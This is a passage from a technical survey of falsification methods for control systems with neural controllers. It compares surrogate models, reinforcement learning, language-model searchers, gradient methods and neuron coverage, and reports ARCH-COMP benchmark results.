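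ConBO-LS, part of the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, tries to falsify all the requirements of a plant at once. It joins them with "and", models how they depend on each other and drops each one once it has a counterexample. Each run starts with a sample of 100 points before the model chooses any, so the averages of 13.7 and 10.1 in the table reflect the initial sample, not Bayesian optimisation. The speed limit is better evidence for the method, since ConBO-LS found violations of it in five runs and random sampling found none. ConBO-LS did worse than random sampling on the low-revs requirement, but it had only 1,500 simulations for ten transmission requirements together, whereas other tools had up to 1,500 for each.

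### The surrogate loop

A surrogate can also imitate the plant itself. The search then attacks the cheap imitation and spends a real simulation only on the most promising input:

```
data ← results of a few real simulations
repeat until the simulation budget is spent:
    surrogate ← fit(data)
    candidate ← input with the lowest robustness found on the surrogate
    trajectory ← simulate the real loop with candidate
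    if robustness(trajectory) < 0: return candidate
    add candidate and trajectory to data
return "no counterexample found"
```

Running the candidate in the real simulation guards against false alarms. If the candidate violates the requirement only on the surrogate, the surrogate is wrong for that input, and the next fit can correct it.

ARIsTEO's developers built it for simulators that need hours for a single run. Its competition surrogate predicts each output from the two previous outputs and two earlier inputs. For one input and one output, the model is

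y(t) = a1 · y(t−1) + a2 · y(t−2) + b1 · u(t−2) + b2 · u(t−3)

One real simulation is enough to fit the linear surrogate's four coefficients. ARIsTEO then searches the surrogate with the toolbox S-TaLiRo, using up to 1,500 fast simulations. Kötz and colleagues point out that this works only while the surrogate behaves much like the plant. A linear model cannot represent a gearbox that changes its behaviour with each shift, which may be why ARIsTEO succeeded in only four runs on the low-revs requirement.

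FlexiFal offers two other surrogates, which Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. One is a neural network that predicts the plant's state from the starting state, the input signal and the time. Algorithms that normally look for inputs that fool neural networks can then search for an unsafe output. For the transmission, training the network took 10 million data points and four hours. After a false alarm, this version excludes only the failed candidate from the search instead of refitting the network, so near-identical candidates remain available.

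The competition version of FlexiFal uses a decision tree that predicts the robustness value directly. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, so every leaf corresponds to a region such as "throttle above 80 in the first segment and brake below 40 in the second". FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction or, if there is none, the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. It simulates random inputs from that region, adds the results to its data and builds a new tree. An engineer can also see from the region which inputs seem to cause the failure. But a leaf's prediction is the average of its training runs, so it can stay positive when a few violations are mixed with many safe runs.

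### Koopman surrogates

An ordinary optimiser can miss the worst input even on a perfect surrogate. FReaK avoids this with a surrogate simple enough for an exact solver. It builds on Koopman operator theory, which describes a nonlinear system by linear equations for a longer list of quantities. Take a system with two variables:

x1(next) = a · x1

x2(next) = b · x2 + c · x1²

The square makes it nonlinear. With z = x1² as a third variable, the equations become

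x1(next) = a · x1, x2(next) = b · x2 + c · z, z(next) = a² · z

which are all linear. FReaK fits linear equations of this kind to simulation data and computes the surrogate's reachable set. Within that set, it looks for the least robust trajectory with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising linear expressions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 can encode the minimums and maximums in the robustness rules, for instance by selecting the moment at which the margin is smallest. The solver can establish that no other input does worse on the surrogate, which random or local search cannot do.

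This guarantee doesn't carry over to the plant, because for most nonlinear systems no finite list of extra variables makes the linear approximation exact. Even x(next) = x² requires x² as an extra variable, then x⁴, then x⁸, and so on without end. Kötz and colleagues add that the approximation works poorly for systems with several resting points or repeating cycles. Even so, in the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK was the best of the 2025 competition's tools on 20 of 21 requirements. With freely chosen input signals, it needed 6.2 simulations on average to violate the low-revs requirement, against 251.3 for random sampling. It did not take part in the 2026 competition.

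### Searching the formula, the run or an automaton

ForeSee searches the requirement as well as the inputs. Its QB-robustness measures only selected parts of a formula, so ForeSee arranges the possible selections as a tree and explores them by Monte Carlo tree search. At each branching, it scores every choice by its results so far, plus a bonus for choices it has rarely tried, and favours the highest score. When it reaches the end of a branch, it runs CMA-ES on the selected part for ten generations and uses the result to update the scores of the choices that led there. ForeSee found violations of the speed limit in eight runs. But on a requirement that the last two of the five cars regularly be at least 15 apart, it found no violation in any run, while random sampling found one in about 12 simulations.

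Other algorithms build the input during the run. For example, a rapidly exploring random tree stores the states that earlier runs reached, picks a random target state, and extends the tree from the stored state nearest the target. This requires access to the plant's state, and the simulator must be able to restart from a stored state or replay the run that reached it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the plant's outputs, chooses the next piece of input and receives a reward. The agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards, but the robustness value of an "always" requirement is a minimum over time. Yamagata and colleagues therefore replace the minimum with the smoothed minimum, −ln(e^(−ρ1) + … + e^(−ρn)), where ρ1 to ρn are the margins at each step. Minimising this is the same as maximising the sum inside the logarithm, so they reward each step with e^(−ρ) − 1. A margin of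 5 metres gives a reward of almost −1, and a violation by 1.2 metres gives +2.3.

The agent needs to observe enough to predict what its next input will do. Yamagata and colleagues tested this on the five cars. When the requirement was that the gap between the last two cars never exceed 40, agents that saw all five positions found a violation in all 100 runs. Agents that received only the reward found none, and random sampling also found none. But on most requirements for Toyota's engine model, random sampling did better than both learning algorithms. Agents see only that model's control error and operating mode, and the error usually fades well before the next input change, so they have little to learn from.

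CRLFal's agent receives causation values as rewards. One of its two networks proposes the next input, and the other estimates future reward. It did well in 2026 with a budget of 100 simulations per run. On the low-revs requirement, it needed 53.3 simulations on average, compared with 472.2 for random sampling. It was slower than random sampling on the first-gear requirement, where the reward has plateaus. Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many samples and its training can be brittle.

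FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine that stands in for the continuous plant. For the transmission, it sets the throttle to one of three levels and the brake to one of two every 2 seconds, and sorts the outputs into classes using the thresholds in the requirement. It runs chosen input sequences on the simulator to build the machine. If the same further inputs produce different outputs after two sequences, the machine needs a separate state for each. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the machine, searches for one that violates the requirement, and FalCAuN tries that path's inputs on the simulator. If the simulator does not show the violation, FalCAuN uses the result as new data to refine the machine. It can reuse the machine for other requirements.

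This works if a few input levels and output classes capture the behaviour that matters. FalCAuN found a violation of the speed limit in all ten runs, after about 448 simulations, but never found one of the low-revs requirement, possibly because three throttle levels are too coarse. It also cannot handle a requirement with a 0.05-second window unless its time step is at least that short, and the number of steps needed would then make the problem too large for the model checker.

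### Language models as searchers

All these methods work with unnamed numbers. An engineer who reads "throttle" and "speed below 120" would press the pedal down before running a single simulation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier to exploit such knowledge. In each round, a language model reads a prompt and proposes one input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt. The full prompt contains:

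- the requirement as an STL formula, and the name of the output it restricts;
- the name, time and permitted range of every input number, such as "throttle level at 0 seconds";
- the ten most recent inputs with their robustness values;
- the output signal of each of those runs, sampled at the times of the control points;
- the critical time point of each run, with the output values at that time.

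The critical time point is the moment that determines the robustness value. For the speed limit, it is when the car goes fastest. For nested formulas, the tool finds it by following the minimums and maximums down to the innermost operator. For example, the earlier cruise control margins were 26.7, 9, −1.2 and 4 metres, and a formula might require that at each of the first three samples the margin be positive either then or one sample later. The "always" takes its minimum at the third sample, but the value there, 4, comes from the fourth sample, which is therefore the critical time point. Lowering the margin at the fourth sample lowers the robustness value, while lowering it at the third has no effect.

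Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which information helps by giving four different prompts to gpt-5-nano, a small model, set to low reasoning effort. The barest prompt gives only numbered inputs, their ranges and robustness values, and each further prompt adds information. The table shows some of the results, in the same format as before, for runs of up to 100 simulations. The two car requirements concern gaps between the five cars. One is that the last gap must regularly stay at 8 or more for 5 seconds, and the other links the last gap to the first.

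| Requirement | Numbers only | Plus formula and names | Plus output signals | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Low revs | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Cars, lasting gap | none | 32.0 (3) | 50.0 (3) | none |
| Cars, linked gaps | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |

Including names in the prompt made the difference for the speed limit. Including output signals did so for the low-revs requirement, where the model has to trade speed against engine revolutions. The bare prompt worked best for the linked gaps, perhaps because the formula, which is hard to relate to the leading car's pedals, misled the model.

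In the main comparison, LLM-Falsifier used a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, on high reasoning effort. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked it against the 2025 competition tools by the number of successful runs, then by the mean number of simulations. It came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six of those 14, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten runs. LLM-Falsifier had only 100 simulations per run, to save money, while the other tools had up to 1,500, so its success rate may be understated. The cap also means that its averages cannot exceed 100. For the lasting gap, for instance, it averaged 58.6 simulations against FReaK's 176.7 but succeeded in only five runs, while FReaK succeeded in all ten.

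It is less clear why the method works. The open-source model gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning is visible, negated the formula and worked out which pedal to press, but it did not produce the main results. Knowledge of cars cannot fully explain the method's success, because even the bare prompt led to speed-limit violations in nine runs out of ten. A tendency to try extreme values would explain those violations, but the comparison does not test this, because it includes uniform random sampling and no sampling of the bounds. The models may also have seen the benchmarks in training, since these have been public for years. Naming the signals would help a model both to recall a known answer and to work one out, so comparing the four prompts cannot show which the model did.

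In the main comparison, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the first-gear or fourth-gear requirement, where the robustness value has plateaus. It also did poorly on most requirements for plants with neural controllers. With gpt-oss-20b in place of gpt-5-mini, it found a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in one of ten runs.

GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, runs a similar loop with the larger model GPT-5 on low reasoning effort. It requests up to eight inputs at a time and discards any that are malformed, out of range or repeated before simulation. Its prompt includes the formula, the signal names and past robustness values. In every run, it found violations of the speed and engine limits on the first attempt. On the low-revs requirement, however, it needed an average of 316.7 simulations, compared with 4.7 for LLM-Falsifier. The two tools used different input formats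 and models, but the gap is consistent with the finding that output signals matter most for this requirement. On both gear requirements, GLLMPro was slower on average than random sampling.

### Why the field counts simulations

Competition entrants run their tools on their own machines, with different versions of the simulation software, so their running times aren't comparable. The number of simulations doesn't depend on the hardware, and it is a fair measure of computational effort when simulation takes up most of the time. Yamagata and colleagues checked this condition for their reinforcement learning agents and found that a run took about as long as one with random inputs in the same software.

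The count omits ARIsTEO's simulations on its surrogate, the hours spent training FlexiFal's neural network, and the work of writing ATheNA's hints. The size of FlexiFal's initial data set was also chosen by trial and error for each benchmark, and the reported averages don't show how much work those trials took. Nor does the count reflect that random sampling can run all its simulations at the same time, whereas most other methods must wait for one result before choosing the next input.

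A language model can take a long time to choose each simulation. On the transmission benchmark, a round of LLM-Falsifier took 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, 10.9 with gpt-5-nano and 81.8 with gpt-5-mini, the strongest of the three. With gpt-5-mini, the 4.7 rounds needed for the low-revs requirement take about 6.4 minutes. Random sampling needs 251.3 simulations with the same kind of input, so it finishes sooner if a simulation takes less than about 1.6 seconds. FReaK needs 1.5 more simulations than LLM-Falsifier, so LLM-Falsifier is faster than FReaK only if each simulation takes more than about four minutes, leaving aside FReaK's own computation. If each simulation took an hour, LLM-Falsifier would need less than five hours and random sampling more than ten days.

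## What does a search gain from looking inside the neural controller?

A black-box search has to infer from past scores how to change the next input. A trained network is an explicit formula, however, so a computer can calculate how its output responds to a small change in its input. If the plant's response is available too, the calculation extends to the whole loop, and one simulation is enough to calculate which way to change every number in the test input. Other methods use less of the loop's structure, such as by replacing the network with an approximation that runs faster, or by testing an image classifier separately from the brakes it controls.

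### Passing a gradient back through the loop

Suppose that one control period takes the loop from state x(k) to

x(k+1) = F(x(k), N(x(k)))

where N is the network and F is the plant's motion over the period. A small change in x(k) affects x(k+1) directly through the plant, and also through the command that the network computes from x(k). The chain rule adds the two effects:

A(k) = ∂F/∂x + ∂F/∂u · ∂N/∂x

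For the cruise control benchmark, with its six state variables, A(k) is a matrix of six rows and six columns. A change in the starting state passes through one such matrix per period, so its effect after K periods is the product

∂x(K)/∂x(0) = A(K−1) · … · A(1) · A(0)

The robustness value of an "always" requirement is the margin h at the worst moment of the run. If that moment is step K, the gradient follows from working backwards:

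λ(K) = ∇h(x(K))

λ(k) = A(k)ᵀ · λ(k+1), for k = K−1, …, 0

Each entry of λ(k) is the change in the robustness value per unit change in one state variable at step k, so λ(0) is the gradient with respect to the starting state. For an outside input w(k) that acts on the plant, such as a gust of wind, the gradient is (∂F/∂w)ᵀ · λ(k+1). One backward pass therefore gives the gradients for all the inputs. Estimating them by changing one number at a time would take an extra simulation for each number, or 40 for the benchmark with five cars in a line.

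The search moves the input a small step against the gradient, simulates the loop again and repeats. It has to find the worst moment again after each simulation, because the step may have changed when that moment occurs.

### Why the gradient can mislead

A loop with one state variable and one neuron (an invented example) is enough to show the main difficulties:

x(k+1) = 1.1 · x(k) − 0.5 · tanh(x(k)) + w(k)

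Without control, the state would drift away from zero by 10 per cent per period. The neuron pushes it back, but its output cannot exceed 1 in size. The matrix A(k) is a single number, 1.1 − 0.5 · (1 − tanh²(x)), which equals 0.6 at x = 0. Far from zero the neuron saturates, meaning that its output hardly changes with x, so A(k) is close to 1.1.

When the state is near zero, the gradient with respect to early inputs is tiny because the controller cancels small disturbances. After 50 periods, the effect of a small early push has been multiplied by 0.6^50, or about eight trillionths. The gradient is correct, but it describes only small changes. A single push of 6 takes the state past 5, where the neuron is too weak to stabilize the plant, and 50 periods later the state is above 120. A search that followed the gradient from a run near zero would leave the early inputs almost unchanged and miss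 this failure.

Beyond 5, the gradient explodes because the factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117 over 50 periods. A change of 0.01 in the starting state therefore moves the final state by more than 1. A step size that suits a run with small gradients would overshoot badly here. In a loop with several variables, some changes can shrink while others grow.

Descent can also end in a local minimum, such as the braking delay of 1.3 seconds in the earlier example. Gradient descent therefore works best as one part of a wider search.

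### The steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos called their method gray-box because it needs neither the plant's equations nor the network's design. It needs only linearisations, the matrices that describe how the loop responds to small changes around a given point, and Simulink can compute these for most models. The method works in continuous time and repeats the following steps:

1. Simulate the loop. Find the critical time t*, which determines the robustness value, and the nearest point z* at which the requirement would fail.
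2. Linearise the loop at sample times along the run, and interpolate between them to get A(t), the effect of the state, and B(t), the effect of the input.
3. Set λ(t*) = x(t*) − z* and solve λ' = −A(t)ᵀλ backwards to time zero.
4. Change the starting state by −h · λ(0) and the input by −h · B(t)ᵀλ(t), where h is the step size. Move any value that falls outside its permitted range back to the boundary.
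5. Simulate again. If the robustness value has fallen, keep the change and enlarge h. Otherwise, undo the change and shrink h.

The method minimises the squared distance between x(t*) and z*, which avoids differentiating the robustness value. It adjusts the input at every instant rather than only at a fixed list of control points.

Their main test was a steam condenser, modeled with five state variables based on the balance of energy and cooling water. The controller was a recurrent network, whose memory of earlier inputs added six more state variables. The tester could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, so the robustness value could be at most 0.25, if the pressure stayed exactly in the middle of the band.

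Descent alone found no violation from a constant flow of 4, though it lowered the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003. Starts at 3.99 and 4.01 also ended just above zero. This may be because the length of λ(t*), by the formula in step 3, equals the remaining distance to the boundary, so the steps get smaller as the run approaches it. In a second example, a small nonlinear system with a five-layer network, descent did cross the boundary, but only by 0.00000077.

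Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined descent with a global search, which sampled inputs until it had gone 50 samples (random sampling) or 30 samples (simulated annealing) without improvement. Descent took over from there. Each method had 50 runs of up to 60 seconds:

| Search | Runs with a violation | Mean lowest robustness | Mean simulations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 s |
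| Simulated annealing | 0 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with descent | 50 | −0.0018 | 87.5 | 15.8 s |
| Annealing with descent | 50 | −0.0016 | 62.3 | 13.1 s |

Linearising the loop roughly doubled the time per simulation, from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but the combined searches needed far fewer simulations. The violations were small, less than half a per cent of the pressure band's width. Part of the gain may come from richer input signals rather than from the linearisation, because descent could change the steam flow at every instant, while random sampling and annealing chose a limited number of values.

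The method requires the network's activation functions, which turn each neuron's weighted input into its output, to be smooth. This excludes the popular ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The condenser later became a competition benchmark. The 2026 method of Kötz and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't need linearisations of the original model.

### Learning how to steer a trajectory

A gradient describes tiny changes, whereas sensitivity describes changes of any size. If ξ(x0, t) is the state at time t of a run that starts at x0, the sensitivity to a shift v in the start is

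Φ(x0, v, t) = ξ(x0 + v, t) − ξ(x0, t)

A tester is more likely to want to know how to shift the start so that the state at time t moves by v, and inverse sensitivity gives that shift. For example, if differences between runs halve every second, moving the state at second 3 by 1 requires shifting the start by 8.

Any two recorded runs provide an exact example of inverse sensitivity, because the difference between their starts and the difference between their states at time t are both known. Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, trained a network on such examples, using 30 or 50 runs for most systems. To falsify a requirement, NeuralExplorer picks a target state in the unsafe region and simulates a run from a random start. The network estimates the shift in the start that would bring the run to the target. NeuralExplorer then simulates a run from the shifted start and repeats the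 correction.

Two of their test systems had neural controllers. For a car that must climb a hill, 8 to 22 per cent of the original distance to the target remained after one correction, and 3 to 12 per cent after five. For a quadrotor, 10 to 67 per cent remained after one correction and 2 to 13 per cent after five. The toolbox S-TaLiRo still found a violation sooner in some of the examples.

*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) improved the method by learning only the direction of the shift, and only for small changes. NExG moves towards the target by a fraction s of the remaining distance at a time and runs a real simulation after every p moves. With exact inverse sensitivity, each simulation would multiply the distance by 1 − s·p. In the main tests, s was 0.5 and p was 2, so a perfect estimate would have reached the target by the first of these simulations. NExG took between 4 and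 17 simulations on average and ended with at most 4 per cent of the original distance remaining. NeuralExplorer took between 10 and 30 and ended with 4 to 23 per cent remaining.

Goyal and colleagues also proved when the corrections must converge. Let η1 and η2 be the smallest and largest factors by which the distance between two runs can change by time t. If ε is the relative error of the learned estimate, the distance after k simulations is at most

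(1 − s·p·γ)^k · (initial distance) + a remainder, with γ = 1 − ε · η2/η1

The remainder comes from the estimate's absolute error. Convergence requires γ to be positive, so ε must be smaller than η1/η2. If some pairs of runs end up a fifth as far apart as they started and others end up twice as far apart, ε must be below 10 per cent. Loops whose gradients vanish in one direction and explode in another therefore also need a very accurate estimate. NExG's mean relative errors ranged from 4.2 to 17 per cent, but the theorem requires a bound on the worst error. η1 and η2 are also hard to obtain in practice, and the method can fail badly for chaotic systems.

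In a comparison with S-TaLiRo, each tool searched for runs that enter a small forbidden box. The table shows means over 250 runs, with a cap of 50 simulations for NExG and of 100 or 150 for S-TaLiRo:

| System | S-TaLiRo: simulations | S-TaLiRo: robustness | NExG: simulations | NExG: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 11 | −0.008 | 3 | −0.008 |
| Unicycle | 81 | 0.009 | 4 | −0.01 |
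| Cruise control, 5-layer network | 150 | 0.81 | 14 | −0.002 |
| Cruise control, 10-layer network | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 |

These tasks suit a tool that steers towards a target. In the five-layer cruise control test, the run had to bring all six state variables into narrow ranges at the same time, including the lead car's speed to within 0.1. In every state in the "unsafe" box, the cars are more than 80 metres apart, well beyond the distance the competition requires. The result shows that NExG can reach a small set of states, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly NExG would find dangerous driving.

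The counts also leave out the training data, which took 40 runs and ten close neighbours of each, or 440 simulations per system. On the pendulum, where NExG saved eight simulations per search, a tester would need to run 55 searches to save as many simulations as the training used. A tester could realistically reuse the learned function across searches, because it does not depend on the requirement. But the falsification method varies only the starting state and cannot yet search over input signals. Both tools also learn entirely from recorded trajectories, so the method gains nothing from the network's weights.

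### Replacing the network with a cheap program

The surrogates described earlier imitate the plant or the whole loop. Synthify keeps the real plant and imitates only the controller, because evaluating a network can take most of a search's computing time. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured this time for a simulated car that follows a road. Over 50 searches, the network took 79 per cent of it, the plant 14 per cent and the search algorithm 7 per cent.

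Synthify replaces the network with a proxy program, which computes each command as a weighted sum of the state variables. For the car, the rounded program was

steering = 0.207 · angle − 0.313 · distance − 0.272

where the angle and distance describe the car's position relative to the centre line. To find the weights, Synthify starts with random ones and tries 50 small variations. It measures how far each variation's commands are from the network's, moves the weights towards the better variations and repeats. Simulated annealing then searches the loop with the proxy in place of the network. Synthify checks each violation with the real network, as in the surrogate loop, and adjusts the weights once after each false alarm.

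Synthify also splits a requirement with several conditions into individual conditions. In each search it usually picks a condition at random, and the rest of the time it picks the one that has come closest to a violation. This makes it less likely to find the same easy failure repeatedly. For a line of four cars with 14 conditions, the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo found a violation of one condition, while Synthify found violations of about three-quarters of them.

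Shi and colleagues compared the two tools on eight systems whose networks had between 440 and 1,200 neurons. Synthify found a violation in every search and Ψ-TaLiRo in 54.5 per cent of them. On the five systems where Ψ-TaLiRo had any success, 50 searches took 97 seconds with Synthify and 543 with Ψ-TaLiRo. The next table shows what happened when Shi and colleagues removed parts of Synthify:

| Version | Successful searches | Time for 50 searches | Conditions violated |
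|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 97.0 s | 83.9% |
| No adjustment after false alarms | 87.5% | 94.5 s | 71.4% |
| No proxy | 51.7% | 781.3 s | 53.1% |
| No splitting of the requirement | 100% | 78.1 s | 46.0% |

The proxy accounts for the speed and, surprisingly, for most of the higher success rate. Each version had the same number of searches, so faster runs alone cannot explain why more searches succeeded. A simple linear controller may make the robustness value vary more smoothly with the input, which would help annealing, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

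The proxy was not always a close copy either. On average, its commands differed from the network's by 19 per cent of their full range. For an oscillator the difference was 40 per cent, yet the proxy caused no false alarms there. The oscillator's failures apparently depended little on the exact commands, and Ψ-TaLiRo also found them in 99 per cent of searches. The results also concern only loops that were already known to fail. Shi and colleagues took their eight systems from a set of 15 and left out the other seven because those had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments.

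Replacing the network with a proxy can save only the time spent running the network. For the road-following car, a search of the same length would run at most 4.7 times as fast, even if the controller took no time to run. If the network took 10 per cent of the time, the limit would be 1.1 times. After Synthify replaced the networks, simulating the plant took two-thirds of the remaining time.

### Testing a perception network separately

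These proxies work poorly when the network reads camera images, because a weighted sum over thousands of pixels is hard to fit and unlikely to behave like the network. Dreossi and colleagues, whose 2017 emergency braking system was mentioned earlier, handled images by dividing the search into three stages.

The first step was to replace the network with two stand-ins, a perfect obstacle detector and one that is always wrong. Starting conditions that are safe with the perfect detector but unsafe with the faulty one form the region of uncertainty, the only place where the network's errors can change the outcome. In an invented example, a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle first appears 20 metres ahead, the car hits it whatever the network does. If it appears 60 metres ahead, the outcome depends on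 how soon the network recognises it.

The next stage tests the network alone, on images that match the region of uncertainty. There are too many possible images to search pixel by pixel, so Dreossi and colleagues generated road scenes from a few adjustable features, such as the position of the car ahead and the brightness. They sampled these features evenly and recorded which scenes the network misclassified. In the final stage, they put those errors back into the loop and simulated the braking.

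This last stage matters because many errors are harmless. In the invented example, a network that misses the obstacle between 60 and 40 metres but recognises it after that still leaves room to stop. At ten images per second, one misclassified image delays braking by only 2 metres. A network that misses the obstacle until it is 20 metres away causes a collision at about 9 metres per second. An accuracy score for the network would not distinguish these cases. The method can still miss failures, because errors may depend on features that the scene generator doesn't vary. Follow-up work in 2018 added misclassified images to the training data, so the search could help improve the network as well as test it.

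### Does covering more neuron activity find more failures?

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which performs much the same operations for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea is that behaviour no test has triggered may contain failures. Ten thousand standard images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

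A controller runs its network repeatedly, so the order and duration of neuron activity may matter as well. *FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines eight coverage measures for control loops. Two apply to single moments: one records whether a neuron's output exceeds a threshold, and the other whether the neuron is among the most active in its layer. Two more require the same behaviour to last for a minimum time. The other four record sharp rises, sharp falls, steady increases and steady decreases. Suppose a neuron's output at five successive control steps is 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5 and a minimum duration of three steps, this run covers the neuron under both the momentary and the lasting threshold measures. A run with outputs 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would cover it only under the momentary measure.

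FalsifAI uses coverage to choose where to search and robustness to guide the search there. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes an outer loop that keeps a queue of promising input signals and an inner loop that looks for neighbouring signals with lower robustness. Signals that trigger new neuron behaviour join the queue even if they bring the run no closer to a violation, which can help the search leave a local minimum.

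Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on a cruise control system, an engine's fuel control and a power converter, with 18 networks, six requirements and more than 12,000 runs. It clearly outperformed two established falsification methods. They also compared it with a version of the tool that tried to cover the space of input signals and ignored the neurons. FalsifAI did not always beat this version, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage was the better guide overall. Some of the gain over the established methods may therefore come from trying more varied inputs, which a tester can do without looking inside the network.

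Studies of networks outside control loops give more reason to doubt that neuron coverage helps. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image slightly to make a network fail, so that they also raised neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for six image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. If coverage helps, suites with higher coverage should contain more successful attacks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with attack success in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and the two were negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results.

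These findings undermine the general assumption that a test suite which activates more neurons will find more failures, but they do not refute FalsifAI. The steering networks predicted an angle for one image at a time, with no car whose motion determined the next image, and a "defect" was a successful attack on a single input. FalsifAI also still minimises robustness, so it does not rely on coverage alone.

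*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier coverage-based tests had found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that their high coverage was incidental. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-based tests were less effective than tests guided by gradients.

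Newer coverage measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, a measure from 2023 that replaces thresholds with the spread of neuron outputs, which for one neuron is the variance. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so extra testing reduces the measured coverage. NLC's developers proposed counting a test only if it raises the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the milder pair comes first, all four tests count and the value is 62.5, but if the extreme pair comes first, the milder pair doesn't count and the value stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42 per cent.

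Threshold measures avoid this problem because a neuron stays covered once a test has covered it. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can never say what share of the network's behaviour the tests have covered. Kim and colleagues accept that such a measure may still help to generate tests, but a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

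## How often do searches find failures, and what does it show when they find none?

Each year, the ARCH-COMP falsification category runs several search tools on the same models. Two of these models, a levitating magnet and a steam condenser, are loops with neural controllers. In 2026, most of the tools found violations on the magnet, but none found any on the condenser. A tool that didn't take part in 2026 had found violations on the condenser in every run in 2025, so a search can find no violations even in a loop that is known to fail.

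### The competition's rules

For each requirement, a team reports how many of its ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations found a violation, and the mean and median number of simulations in those runs. In the free input format, a team chooses how to turn numbers into a signal, provided the choice is reasonable and doesn't build in knowledge of the answer. The fixed format prescribes the signal's form, usually a set number of constant segments. Such signals are also allowed in the free format, so any violation found in the fixed format also counts in the free one.

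The independent checker, which the competition has used since 2021, tests whether the input signal behind each reported violation stays within the permitted ranges, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness value agrees with that verdict. Some mismatches are harmless. The fuel-control benchmark requires a throttle angle below 61.2 degrees, but the file format rounded some signals just below that limit to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them. The checker also rejected several violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported on the magnet. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues write in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (2025) that manual inspection confirmed these violations, but that nobody had time to find the fault in the checker. The checker still did not confirm the two tools' magnet results in 2026.

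The checker can confirm a counterexample with a single simulation. A run that found nothing gives it nothing to confirm.

### Results on the neural benchmarks

The magnet has three requirements, two of which appeared earlier. The basic one requires the magnet to settle within a tolerance band after the reference position jumps, and the second is a variant with a wider band. The third, the start-up requirement, covers only the first 3 seconds, with the reference between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 within the first second. At some point between 1 and 1.5 seconds, it must begin a half-second stretch in the range 1.75 to 2.25. It must then stay between 1.825 and 2.175 throughout the third second.

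The table shows the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues. As before, each entry is the mean number of simulations per successful run, with the number of successful runs in brackets if there were fewer than ten. A dash means there is no result.

| Requirement and input format | Uniform random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, free | 38.6 | 25.0 (3) | 198.3 | 72.9 | 366.9 | – |
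| Magnet, fixed | 277.2 | 129.2 | 52.9 | 126.6 | 75.9 | 158.2 |
| Wider band, free | – | none | none | 326.1 (9) | none | – |
| Wider band, fixed | – | 357.8 (4) | 305.0 (1) | 808.8 (5) | none | 170.1 |
| Start-up, free | – | none | none | none | none | – |
| Start-up, fixed | 457.1 (8) | 141.5 | 227.6 | none | 143.7 | – |
| Condenser, free | – | none | none | none | none | – |
| Condenser, fixed | – | none | none | none | none | – |

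FalCAuN also tried the condenser in the free format and found nothing. CRLFal and FlexiFal have no results on these requirements.

On the basic magnet requirement in the free format, random sampling succeeded in every run and needed fewer simulations than ATheNA, ForeSee or ConBO-LS. ARIsTEO's average of 25 simulations is lower than random sampling's, but it excludes seven failed runs. If those runs used their full budget, ARIsTEO ran about 3,500 simulations for each violation it found. Only Part-X, an algorithm that also estimates what share of the inputs fail, clearly did better than random sampling, with an average of 15.2.

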